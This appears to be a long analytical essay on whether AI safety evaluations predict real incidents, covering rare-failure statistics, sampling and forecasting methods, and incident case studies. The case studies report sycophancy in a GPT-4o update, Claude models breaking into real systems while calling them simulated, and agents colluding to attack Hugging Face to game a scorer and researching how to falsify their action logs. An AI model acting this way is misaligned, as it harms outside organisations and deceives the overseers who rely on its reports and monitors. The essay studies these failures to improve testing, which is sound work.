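The 3/*n* rule works for failures that the grader can already recognize. Before GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI also predicted that no *new* kind of misaligned behavior would appear in its live traffic at a rate above about 0.003%. Williams and colleagues derive that threshold from a sample of about 700,000 conversations. They assume that there are at most ten new kinds of misbehavior and that an audit finds every kind that appears at least ten times, and they allow a 5% chance of missing at least one.

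Dividing the 5% among ten kinds leaves each with a 0.5% chance of being missed. A behavior must appear 20 times on average to have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times. The threshold is 20 / 700,000, or 0.00286%. That is nearly seven times the 3/*n* bound for the same sample, mostly because the audit needs ten cases instead of one.

OpenAI's audit found nothing new, but a behavior just below the detection threshold could still occur about 28,600 times in a billion conversations, and ten such behaviors could together occur about 286,000 times. The result also depends on OpenAI's assumption that the audit catches any behavior that appears ten times. The main evidence for this assumption is the calculator-hacking case, but ten cases of subtle deception that look like honest mistakes would be much harder to recognize as a pattern.

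The threshold applies to live traffic, so it offers less assurance before release. If calculator hacking had been new in GPT-5.4, the simulation would have shown it at 1.7 per 100,000, below the threshold for a sample of that size, although its live rate was 12 times the threshold.

Many rare failures can add up even if each is below the threshold. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate the total probability that the next conversation will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The classic estimate, from the statistician I. J. Good in 1953, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 12 kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 100,000 conversations, about 12 in every 100,000 further conversations should contain a new kind.

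Li and colleagues turn this idea into an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing once the bound is low enough. On records of real coding agents, their bound was tighter than a standard one that allows only a single check. Their method can also adjust for differences between test tasks and real use, if the developer knows what those differences are.

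### Making rare failures common

*Importance sampling* draws on cases where failure is likely, then gives each failure less weight to make up for it. If a test uses a certain kind of prompt 1,000 times as often as real users do, each failure on such a prompt counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimated rate is the average of

(probability of the case in real use / probability of the case in the test) × (1 if the model fails, 0 if not).

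Much of the recent work on language models builds on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton gave three tiny language models random strings of tokens, the word fragments that models read, and estimated how often each model would predict a particular next token. The problem was small enough that they could check their estimates against the true rates, which they measured with about 4.3 billion runs. They selected tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few to expect to see the chosen token even once.

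One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the target token more likely. Another, *activation extrapolation*, needs no example of the failure. Its main version splits the model's internal state on each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real runs into 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target token. It is accurate only if the two parts vary independently, which in practice is only approximately true.

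On the largest of the three models, the published errors imply that the best importance sampler was typically off by a factor of about 5 and the recombination method by a factor of about 9. A single well-chosen estimate used for every token would be off by a factor of about 14. Both methods improved on that, but even the best was imprecise. The task was also much simpler than predicting dangerous behavior, and a developer worried about one token could block it without estimating its probability.

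The methods are probably less accurate in practice than these results suggest. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true rates, which a developer would not have. Many of the unadjusted estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depends on whether overestimates or underestimates matter more. Their own method was usually more accurate than recombination when the two mattered about equally. When underestimates were much worse, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate, which may be the preferable error for a catastrophic harm.

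In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to whole replies to estimate the probability that a model will answer a given query harmfully. A single reply can't show this probability because a model's replies are partly random. They gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely reply, and 74.0% harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries per request. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate for its most likely reply but reached only 63.9% over 10,000 tries, so a test with one reply per request would have missed the difference between the two models.

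To avoid sampling 10,000 replies, Angell and colleagues steer the model to be less safe. They sample replies from the steered version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the steered version. If the steered version writes a certain reply 10% of the time and the original writes it 0.001% of the time, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a case. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

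That comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary replies had produced no harm, so nobody has directly checked the method's smallest estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors of commercial models usually lack.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a similar approach to benchmark questions. It reports that failures cluster in recognizable patterns, so a sampler can learn where they are likely to occur. The paper estimated error rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of about 1% of the rate.

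*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works on closed models because it needs only prompts and replies. It estimates the probability of a rare event by multiplying the probabilities of a series of more common steps. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extreme one, the extreme reply has a probability of 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 replies, Eshra and colleagues could estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce wastefully long output. But the prompts came from an artificial generator, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

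### Forecasting the worst query

An estimate for one query is a poor guide to another, even one with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes and estimated a 1.3 in 10 million chance of a harmful reply. They then had another model reword the request 25 times. One ordinary-looking rewording, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", had a 28% chance, about two million times as high. A developer therefore needs to know how bad the worst query that users send will be.

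Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from a small sample. They start with each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's reply to it will show the unwanted behavior, and look at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows. The method has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for riskier queries.
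2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries with at least this score) = *a* × score + *b*.
3. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same fraction. If the riskiest 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase. After two more increases, the forecast for the riskiest 1 in 100,000 is about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%. This pattern comes from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

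Jones and colleagues tested this on four Anthropic models with AI-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most tests, the "behavior" was writing one particular sentence containing harmful information, because they could calculate its probability without sampling replies. They compared their forecasts with those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts the average errors into factors:

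| Forecast | Jones and colleagues | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 20 | 330 |

The bell curve also underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, against 34% for Jones and colleagues' method. An average error of a factor of 50 is still large. With an error of that size, a forecast of 1 in a million could mean a true risk anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 million. Most forecasts were closer than that, with 72% of the worst-query forecasts within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

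A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to what a developer wants to know, because it sampled actual replies and checked them for a key piece of the dangerous information. The average error was a factor of only 1.5, probably in part because many of the probabilities were already high, which left less room for large errors. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

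These tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would take six. A line fitted to ten points could be far off over that distance, and no one has checked it. Jones and colleagues think this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, and they may be right.

Angell and colleagues tried a related forecast with their own estimates. If a share *F* of queries has a risk below some level, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is 1 − *F*ⁿ. Their forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because they used about 2,300 queries to forecast the risk in about 5,400 others, and randomly divided rewordings of the same 309 requests between the two groups.

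### From risk per use to expected incidents

The expected number of incidents is the number of uses multiplied by the average risk per use. With a million queries a day and a risk of 1 in a million per query, a developer should expect an average of one incident a day. Some days will have several incidents and others none, so the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. This is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the risk per query and *n* is the number of queries that day. As with Abelson's batters, a risk that is negligible on each occasion can matter a great deal over many, although its correlation with any single outcome would be close to zero.

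If the risk estimate is wrong, the forecast is wrong by the same factor. If the estimate of 1 in a million could be off by a factor of 20 either way, the developer should plan for between 20 incidents a day and one every 20 days.

### Where extrapolation fails

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear among a million, so Williams and colleagues suggest adding importance sampling to deployment simulation to give rare requests more weight. They acknowledge that this won't help if old conversations don't prompt the model to use its new abilities. Reweighting can't add requests that are missing from the data, and new tools can create harms that no earlier conversation could have contained.

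Coordinated misuse changes which queries people send. Real attackers adapt to the model, but Jones and colleagues assume they don't. Someone whose request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success can send it 1,000 times and have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If they find a wording that works and post it online, a query that appeared once in 10 million conversations might now appear once in 10,000. The number of incidents would rise a thousandfold even though the model hadn't changed. For deliberate misuse, the worst-query forecast is therefore more useful than the average risk, but it still covers only the kinds of queries in the sample.

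**Copies of one model can fail together.** Every copy has the same weights, so an input that makes one fail will probably make the others fail. An average of one failure a day could mean roughly one every day, or 1,000 on a single day every three years, such as when a popular website adds text that the model misreads. A company can handle one failure a day much more easily than 1,000 at once. A month of testing would have a 97% chance of missing the bad day. And if failure depends entirely on the day, a million clean conversations spread over 30 days amount to only 30 trials, which puts the upper bound on the daily chance of failure at about 10%.

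Evaluation awareness could have a similar effect. If a model recognizes a test and decides to behave well throughout, its 100,000 clean replies all reflect one decision. Kaur notes that more such trials can't provide information beyond that decision.

**Severity can matter more than frequency.** Suppose one fault costs someone $10 in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and another causes $10 billion in damage in 1 of every 100 million. A test of a million conversations would show the first fault about 100 times and would have a 99% chance of missing the second. Yet the expected cost per million conversations is $1,000 for the first and $100 million for the second. An estimate that is off by a factor of 50 may be tolerable for the first fault, but for the second it could determine whether the model is worth releasing.

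Kaur concludes that when a harm is too rare for any benchmark of practical size to detect, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. One option is a red-teaming method that nearly always succeeds against an unsafe model and rarely against a safe one. In Kaur's example, where those success rates are 90% and 10%, one failed attack gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response on a benchmark designed to test for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But those success rates are hard to know, because a developer can measure how well a method exposes a catastrophic fault only by testing it on models known to have one.

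## Incidents compared with what evaluations had shown beforehand

After a model does something harmful, researchers can check its earlier test results for warning signs. AI companies have published unusually detailed accounts of two kinds of failure. In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. In 2026, several companies' models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Because these break-ins happened in testing, they are evidence of what models can do to real systems, but not of how often customers would encounter such behavior.

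### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring an older version on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's automated tests generally looked good before the launch, and that the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style. The company decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' concerns. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers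 working on related problems.

The A/B test was highly realistic because real users asked the model their own questions. It still failed to catch the flattery because it measured whether users liked the answers, not whether the answers were good for them. One of its measures was how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the model was likely to score well on it because OpenAI had just started using those clicks in training. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the flattery worse.

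OpenAI now says the launch was a mistake and has promised to block releases when testers are uneasy in this way, even if the quantitative results look good. That policy may be sensible, but the case doesn't establish that testers' impressions predict problems, because OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they feel uneasy about most changes in tone, they were right this time partly by chance.

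### Claude's break-ins

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered real systems without permission. All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment online. The models also ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in the released versions.

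In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout its written reasoning, the model kept describing the situation as a simulation. Anthropic later showed evidence from the incident piece by piece to fresh copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

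Anthropic says its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. However, earlier tests had found milder forms of the two faults Anthropic now blames, recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model continue. For example, Claude Fable 5 had rationalized price-fixing in a business test. The tests had found the kind of fault involved but gave little idea of how much damage it could do.

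Another result came closer to a warning about Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, one with and one without tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as giving up when a task is impossible. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the "run-to-run variance" Anthropic had seen before. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now considers this choice a mistake that probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

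Anthropic doesn't specify what varied between runs, and whether it was right to discount the gap depends on that. If repeated tests of the same model gave different scores, more testing could have shown which version was safer. If models trained in the same way turned out differently, the variation was a reason to doubt that the missing practice had caused the gap, but not a reason to ignore the gap, because Anthropic was choosing between two finished models rather than two training methods.

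### Tests written with hindsight

Anthropic then built simulations of the incidents and ran eight of its models through them. One is a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution is out of bounds. Another gives the model ordinary programming work that it can't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in. The table shows how often each model did something severely harmful in the first and tried to escape in the second:

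| Model | Severe harm, capture-the-flag | Escape attempt, programming | In one of the four incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | no |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | yes (an early version) |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | yes |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | no |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | no |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | no |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | no |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | yes |

Mythos 5, one of the three models with real incidents, has an unusually high rate on the capture-the-flag test, as expected if the test predicts incidents. But the other two have the second- and third-lowest rates. Across all eight models, the correlation between this rate and involvement in an incident is .32; without Mythos 5, it is −.38. Neither figure means much, because there are so few models and they probably had unequal chances to cause an incident. Some may never have run in the faulty environment.

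The two simulations' rankings of the models don't match each other either. Their rank correlation is 0, although with eight models the true value could be anywhere from about −.7 to .7. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to attempt an escape, but its own chart puts Sonnet 4.6 higher. A third simulation, based on the attack on Hugging Face described below, can't rank the models because none of them carried out the attack.

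Anthropic is wary of using these tests to rank its models. An automated auditor runs the scenarios and tries to bring out bad behavior, so the results depend on its methods. Whenever a model did something severely harmful in the capture-the-flag test, it had correctly identified at least part of the situation as fake.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behavior for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company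 that hosts AI models and data.

Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They expected it to check whether they had found the answer in the intended way, but the investigators believe OpenAI had not switched on that check.

Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on different models, including an unreleased one that OpenAI calls highly persistent. Sol's earlier test results can therefore explain only part of what happened, but they did contain a warning. On June 26, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

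Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't settle on an estimate of its ability. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

METR nevertheless found something "reassuring" in Sol's open misbehavior, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. This suggested that the company would also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. The attack doesn't refute this argument, since the agents were mostly trying to pass a test and said so in their reasoning. But METR had also worried that models might learn to evade monitoring. During the incident, agents researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained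 small falsifications.

OpenAI had published a similar warning. R&D World reported in June that the system card for GPT-5.6 mentioned "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". The version of the card dated July 9, a day after the agents began exchanging messages, adds that Sol took seriously objectionable actions more often than its predecessor, though "absolute rates remain low". In one case, Sol copied login credentials between machines without permission. OpenAI also reported that Sol couldn't carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself.

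Those statements could all be accurate and still poorly predict what happened in July. A low rate per task is less reassuring when tens of thousands of agents are working at once. The agents also achieved things together that they couldn't have achieved alone, and one sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Testing one agent at a time can measure an agent's tendency to cheat but can't show what it will do after hundreds of others offer to help. The attack surprised even one of the investigators, who wrote Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

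### Incident counts as a criterion

Researchers could go beyond individual cases by correlating models' safety scores with the number of incidents in a public database, but they would first have to decide what counts as one incident. Seven hundred agents attacked Hugging Face and only one carried out the Mythos 5 attack, but a database would probably list each attack as one entry.

The number of known incidents also depends on whether anyone looks for them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21. Anthropic found three incidents within two days. It reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

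Anthropic's known total rose from zero to four in about a month because of better searching, so a company's total of zero may only reflect a lack of searching. Before the searching improved, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Automated searches can miss serious cases. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A database built with such a monitor would tend to omit incidents in which the model's reasoning explains away its actions.

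Companies also control much of what outsiders learn. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who say they found no important redactions beyond those they noted. They also say they considered, while drafting it, whether it might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything. If careful companies both build safer models and report more of their failures, better safety scores could coincide with more known incidents.

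Press coverage adds another bias, because journalists are much more likely to write about a fault in ChatGPT than about the same fault in a model with a few thousand users. Even for harms with many documented cases, such as scams that use AI-generated content, Bengio and colleagues say that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited.

Classifying an incident can be difficult too. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning and recklessness were also at fault. A count of alignment failures would therefore have changed between July and September.

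An incident rate depends on which uses it counts. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched, or about 4 in 100,000. In the capture-the-flag simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The two figures are compatible because every simulated run contains a trap that real test environments contained only by accident. Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in deployment, so nobody can convert the 82% into a forecast.

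### What a useful study would need

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, including tests of how often AI agents cheat. Gray Swan reported that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the bottom of the ranking, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. With scores this far apart, range restriction shouldn't be much of a problem, so the tracker would be a good starting point for studying whether safety scores predict incidents.

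The study would need data on how much people use each model. Suppose people give 100 million tasks to a model that cheats 0.8% of the time and 1 million tasks to one that cheats 62.8% of the time. Suppose also 1 in 10,000 cases of cheating becomes a public incident. The first model would cause 80 incidents and the second about 63. These totals would make the test seem to rank the models in the wrong order, even though it had predicted both cheating rates perfectly.

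Every model's failures would also need an equal chance of being discovered. For instance, one outside team could review a random sample of each company's records using the same methods. The researchers would have to use scores from before the incidents and count only harms that cheating could plausibly cause, because including other behavior, such as flattery, would add noise.

Detecting a difference in incident rates between models would also take many incidents. If two models do the same amount of work and one causes incidents twice as often, a study would need about 70 incidents in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic's four incidents, spread over four models, are far too few.

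### The releases nobody investigates

A single incident can disprove a sweeping claim. Incidents have shown that good test results and satisfied users don't guarantee a safe update, and that telling a model it has no internet access doesn't guarantee it will stay within its exercise. Incident reports alone can't be used to calculate a validity coefficient, because that also requires data on the releases that caused no known harm.

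Incident reports alone cannot show how well tests predict incidents, because they leave out how often the same warnings preceded harmless releases. Suppose a company makes 100 releases, five of them lead to incidents, and investigators find that test results had contained a warning in four of the five cases. If the same kind of warning preceded only five of the 95 harmless releases, the correlation between warnings and incidents is .57. If it preceded 76 of them, the correlation is zero.

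*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time in AISI's own cybersecurity tests. An investigator who searches a model's old test results for signs of cheating after an incident will therefore probably find some. METR's warning about Sol was more informative because METR compared models and found that Sol cheated the most.

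A single case can also be misleadingly encouraging. In July, Anthropic noted that the newest of the three models had stopped attacking once it recognized that its target was real, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. When Anthropic later replayed that moment many times, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

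## How to report a weak but real signal

OpenAI correctly forecast a rise in hateful content for GPT-5.4 but missed a tripling of calculator hacking. Using only accurate numbers, the company could present results like these as proof that its method works, and a critic could dismiss them as worthless. Readers can judge for themselves only if the report gives them enough information.

### What to include

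A report should start with the exact claim and its criterion. "The new model is less hateful" could refer to its score on difficult prompts, how often it produces hateful output in ordinary chats, or the number of complaints, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others. Some tests aren't meant to predict a rate. OpenAI considers traditional evaluations better for harms that are severe but rare, and simulation better for the range of problems likely in live traffic. A stress test can still be worth running, as long as nobody presents its failure rate as a forecast.

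The estimate needs an interval based on the number of models, or on the number of developers if each developer's models behave alike. An evaluator who asks 18 models 10,000 questions each still has only 18 cases for estimating how well the evaluation predicts behavior in deployment.

A report should give the estimate alongside the forecast that could have been made without the test, which is usually the previous model's rate. A median error of a factor of 1.5 is less impressive when assuming no change did about as well.

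A report on rare harms should give rates, ratios and expected numbers of cases, because *r* will be close to zero even for a useful test. If a simulation of 200,000 replies contains no failures, a forecast of exactly zero would get an infinite penalty under OpenAI's scoring rule once a single failure occurred in live traffic. Williams and colleagues therefore add 0.5 to the number of failures and 1 to the number of replies, which raises the forecast from zero to about 0.25 per 100,000.

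Evaluators should also commit to the forecast, the grader and the measurement period before anyone sees the outcome. Otherwise they can unintentionally choose whichever version fits the outcome.

Finally, evaluators should publish the predictions that failed. If OpenAI had left out the five worst of its 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, the median error would have fallen only from a factor of 1.5 to 1.3, but the worst error would have fallen from 21 to 1.7, and readers would not have known how badly the method could fail.

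### The smallest effect worth acting on

Statisticians judge whether a signal is too weak to matter by comparing it with the *smallest effect size of interest*, the smallest effect that would change what somebody does or believes. For a safety test, the best way to set this threshold is from the consequences of a decision.

Suppose a developer has to choose between two models and knows nothing else about their safety. The worse model would do *D* dollars more harm, and the test costs *C* dollars. A coin flip picks the worse model half the time, for an expected loss of *D*/2. A test that picks the better model with probability *p* reduces the expected loss to (1 − *p*)*D*. The test therefore pays for itself if

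*p* > ½ + *C*/*D*.

If a test costs $50,000 and a wrong choice costs $1 million, the test has to be right more than 55% of the time to be worth its cost. The forecasts from WildChat, which were right 63.9% of the time, would meet that threshold.

The threshold can also be expressed as a correlation. If test scores and behavior follow a joint bell curve, the chance that the test ranks two random models correctly is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, so 55% corresponds to an *r* of about .16. With $10 million at stake instead of $1 million, the threshold drops to about .02. A developer who already has a forecast that is right 60% of the time should replace the ½ with .60, since the test has to improve on that forecast.

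Many harms have no obvious price. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter by the psychologist Daniël Lakens, describes an alternative from medicine, in which researchers compare changes in patients' scores with whether the patients say they feel better. One study used this method to estimate that a score on a common depression questionnaire has to fall by 17.5% to make a meaningful difference. An evaluator could similarly ask how often a model has to be rude before users start to notice. This method won't work for deception, because deception does the most harm when nobody notices it.

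*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) proposes that, if there is no practical basis for setting a threshold for a worthwhile effect, researchers use the smallest effect their study could reliably detect. This seems a bad idea for safety tests. With 18 models, the threshold would be a correlation of about .6, so a very useful test could count as having no worthwhile validity just because the evaluator had little data.

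Evaluators should set the margin for judging their results before they see them, because afterward anyone can find a margin wide enough to pass. *PRISM* (2026), a study of changing tool-using models' behavior through their internal activity, applied a reviewer's suggested margin of 7 percentage points after its researchers had inspected the main outcomes. All five comparisons fell within that margin. The paper discloses this and calls the analysis exploratory.

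A threshold set in advance can still be poorly justified. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) treats differences of less than 5 points within a group of eight similarly scoring models as negligible because the gap between that group and another was 30 to 48 points. That may be fine for the trait it measures, but a difference of 5 percentage points in a misbehavior rate would mean 5,000 more cases in every 100,000 conversations.

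### No relation, or too little data?

A correlation that isn't statistically significant may mean that the test is useless or that the study was too small to tell. An *equivalence test* can distinguish these cases. The tutorial *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* describes it as a way to check whether the observed effect is "surprisingly small", assuming the true effect is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest.

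Lakens's chapter gives an example in which researchers tire people out by having them carry heavy boxes and want to be sure this doesn't also change their mood. The tired group's mood is 0.32 points lower, and the researchers consider anything under half a point too small to matter. With 15 people in each group, the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35. This includes both zero and differences large enough to matter, so the result is inconclusive. With 200 people in each group and the same difference, the interval runs from −0.498 to −0.142, so the researchers can conclude that carrying the boxes affected mood, but too little to matter.

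The procedure is really two one-sided tests, one against each end of the range of negligible effects. If each uses the 5% level, both succeed when the 90% interval lies entirely inside that range. For correlations, the calculation uses the same conversion to *z* as an ordinary confidence interval. The table applies it to some invented validity studies, with .16 as the smallest correlation of interest:

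| Observed *r* | Models | 95% interval | What the evaluator can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| .40 | 100 | .22 to .55 | large enough to matter |
| .25 | 100 | .06 to .43 | above zero, but possibly too small to matter |
| .08 | 1,000 | .02 to .14 | above zero and too small to matter |
| .02 | 400 | −.08 to .12 | too small to matter |
| .02 | 18 | −.45 to .48 | undetermined |

The last row has the same numbers as Wang and colleagues' comparison of AgentHarm with R-Judge. Their near-zero correlation is good evidence against a strong trade-off between the two tests, but poor evidence that they are unrelated. Even if the true correlation were zero, a study would need well over 300 models to have an 80% chance of ruling out correlations of .16 or more. So for now, most studies that compare models can't show that a safety test has no useful validity.

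Evaluators can still report which effect sizes their data rule out. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can report on their own computation, gives the smallest margin its data support instead of choosing one. With 18 models and an *r* of .02, that margin is about .42. Readers can then apply their own threshold, which helps when the evaluator doesn't know what decisions the result will inform.

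### Should evaluators call a validity "small" or "large"?

Without fixed labels that evaluators share, companies will choose their own adjectives. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI calls its forecasts "highly correlated with production outcomes" but gives no number beside the phrase. If "high" had an agreed meaning, readers could at least check whether the company had used it correctly.

I would still hold off on labels such as "large", mainly because there is nothing to base them on. Gignac and Szodorai used 708 correlations to work out what was typical in psychology, whereas the most direct evidence on AI safety tests covers four releases by one company. If we borrowed the psychology labels, a "large" validity would mean one that is large for a study of people.

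The labels would also be easy to game. OpenAI's results give a correlation of .91 when pooled across behaviors and releases, but only .39 between the predicted and actual changes in GPT-5.4's 20 behaviors. A company could report the first figure and call its method's validity "very large", even though the second is closer to what a developer needs to know before replacing a model.

Evaluators could instead standardize the conclusions in the table, such as "too small to matter" and "undetermined", and always state the threshold. A reader who disagrees with a threshold can propose another one and redo the comparison. This also fits what Anvari and colleagues demand, which is arguments that others can check. Labels might become useful once there are dozens of validity estimates for the same kind of prediction.

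### A worked example: hateful content in GPT-5.4

OpenAI's grader flagged 17.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies as hateful. A simulation forecast a rate of 25.1 for GPT-5.4, and the live rate was 39.0. OpenAI finished the simulation only after the release. If it had finished earlier, an evaluator could have published the following statement before release. The statement's threshold for adding reviewers is invented.

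> We expect our grader to flag about 25 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies as hateful, compared with 17.8 for GPT-5.2. This covers ChatGPT conversations without attachments, from users who let us train on their data. The true figure could plausibly be from 10 to 60, based on 18 forecasts of disallowed content that we reconstructed for our last two releases, 16 of which were within a factor of 2.4 of the live rate. Two releases are very few, so even this range may be too narrow. The range includes no change, but we think a rise is more likely. In simulation, GPT-5.4 produced hateful replies 1.8 times as often as GPT-5.2, and when our reconstructed forecasts predicted a change of at least 1.5 times, they got the direction right in six of eight cases. That would be about 7,300 more flagged replies per 100 million. We would add reviewers for a rise of 5 per 100,000 or more, but we can't yet tell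 whether the rise will be that large. We will measure the rate from 7 to 21 days after release and publish it whatever it is.

The range of 10 to 60 is wide because it allows for differences between the simulation and real use, as well as for chance in which conversations were sampled. With about 50 flagged replies in some 200,000 simulated conversations, a 95% interval that allowed only for chance would have been roughly 19 to 33 per 100,000. The live rate fell outside that interval.

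The follow-up could have been:

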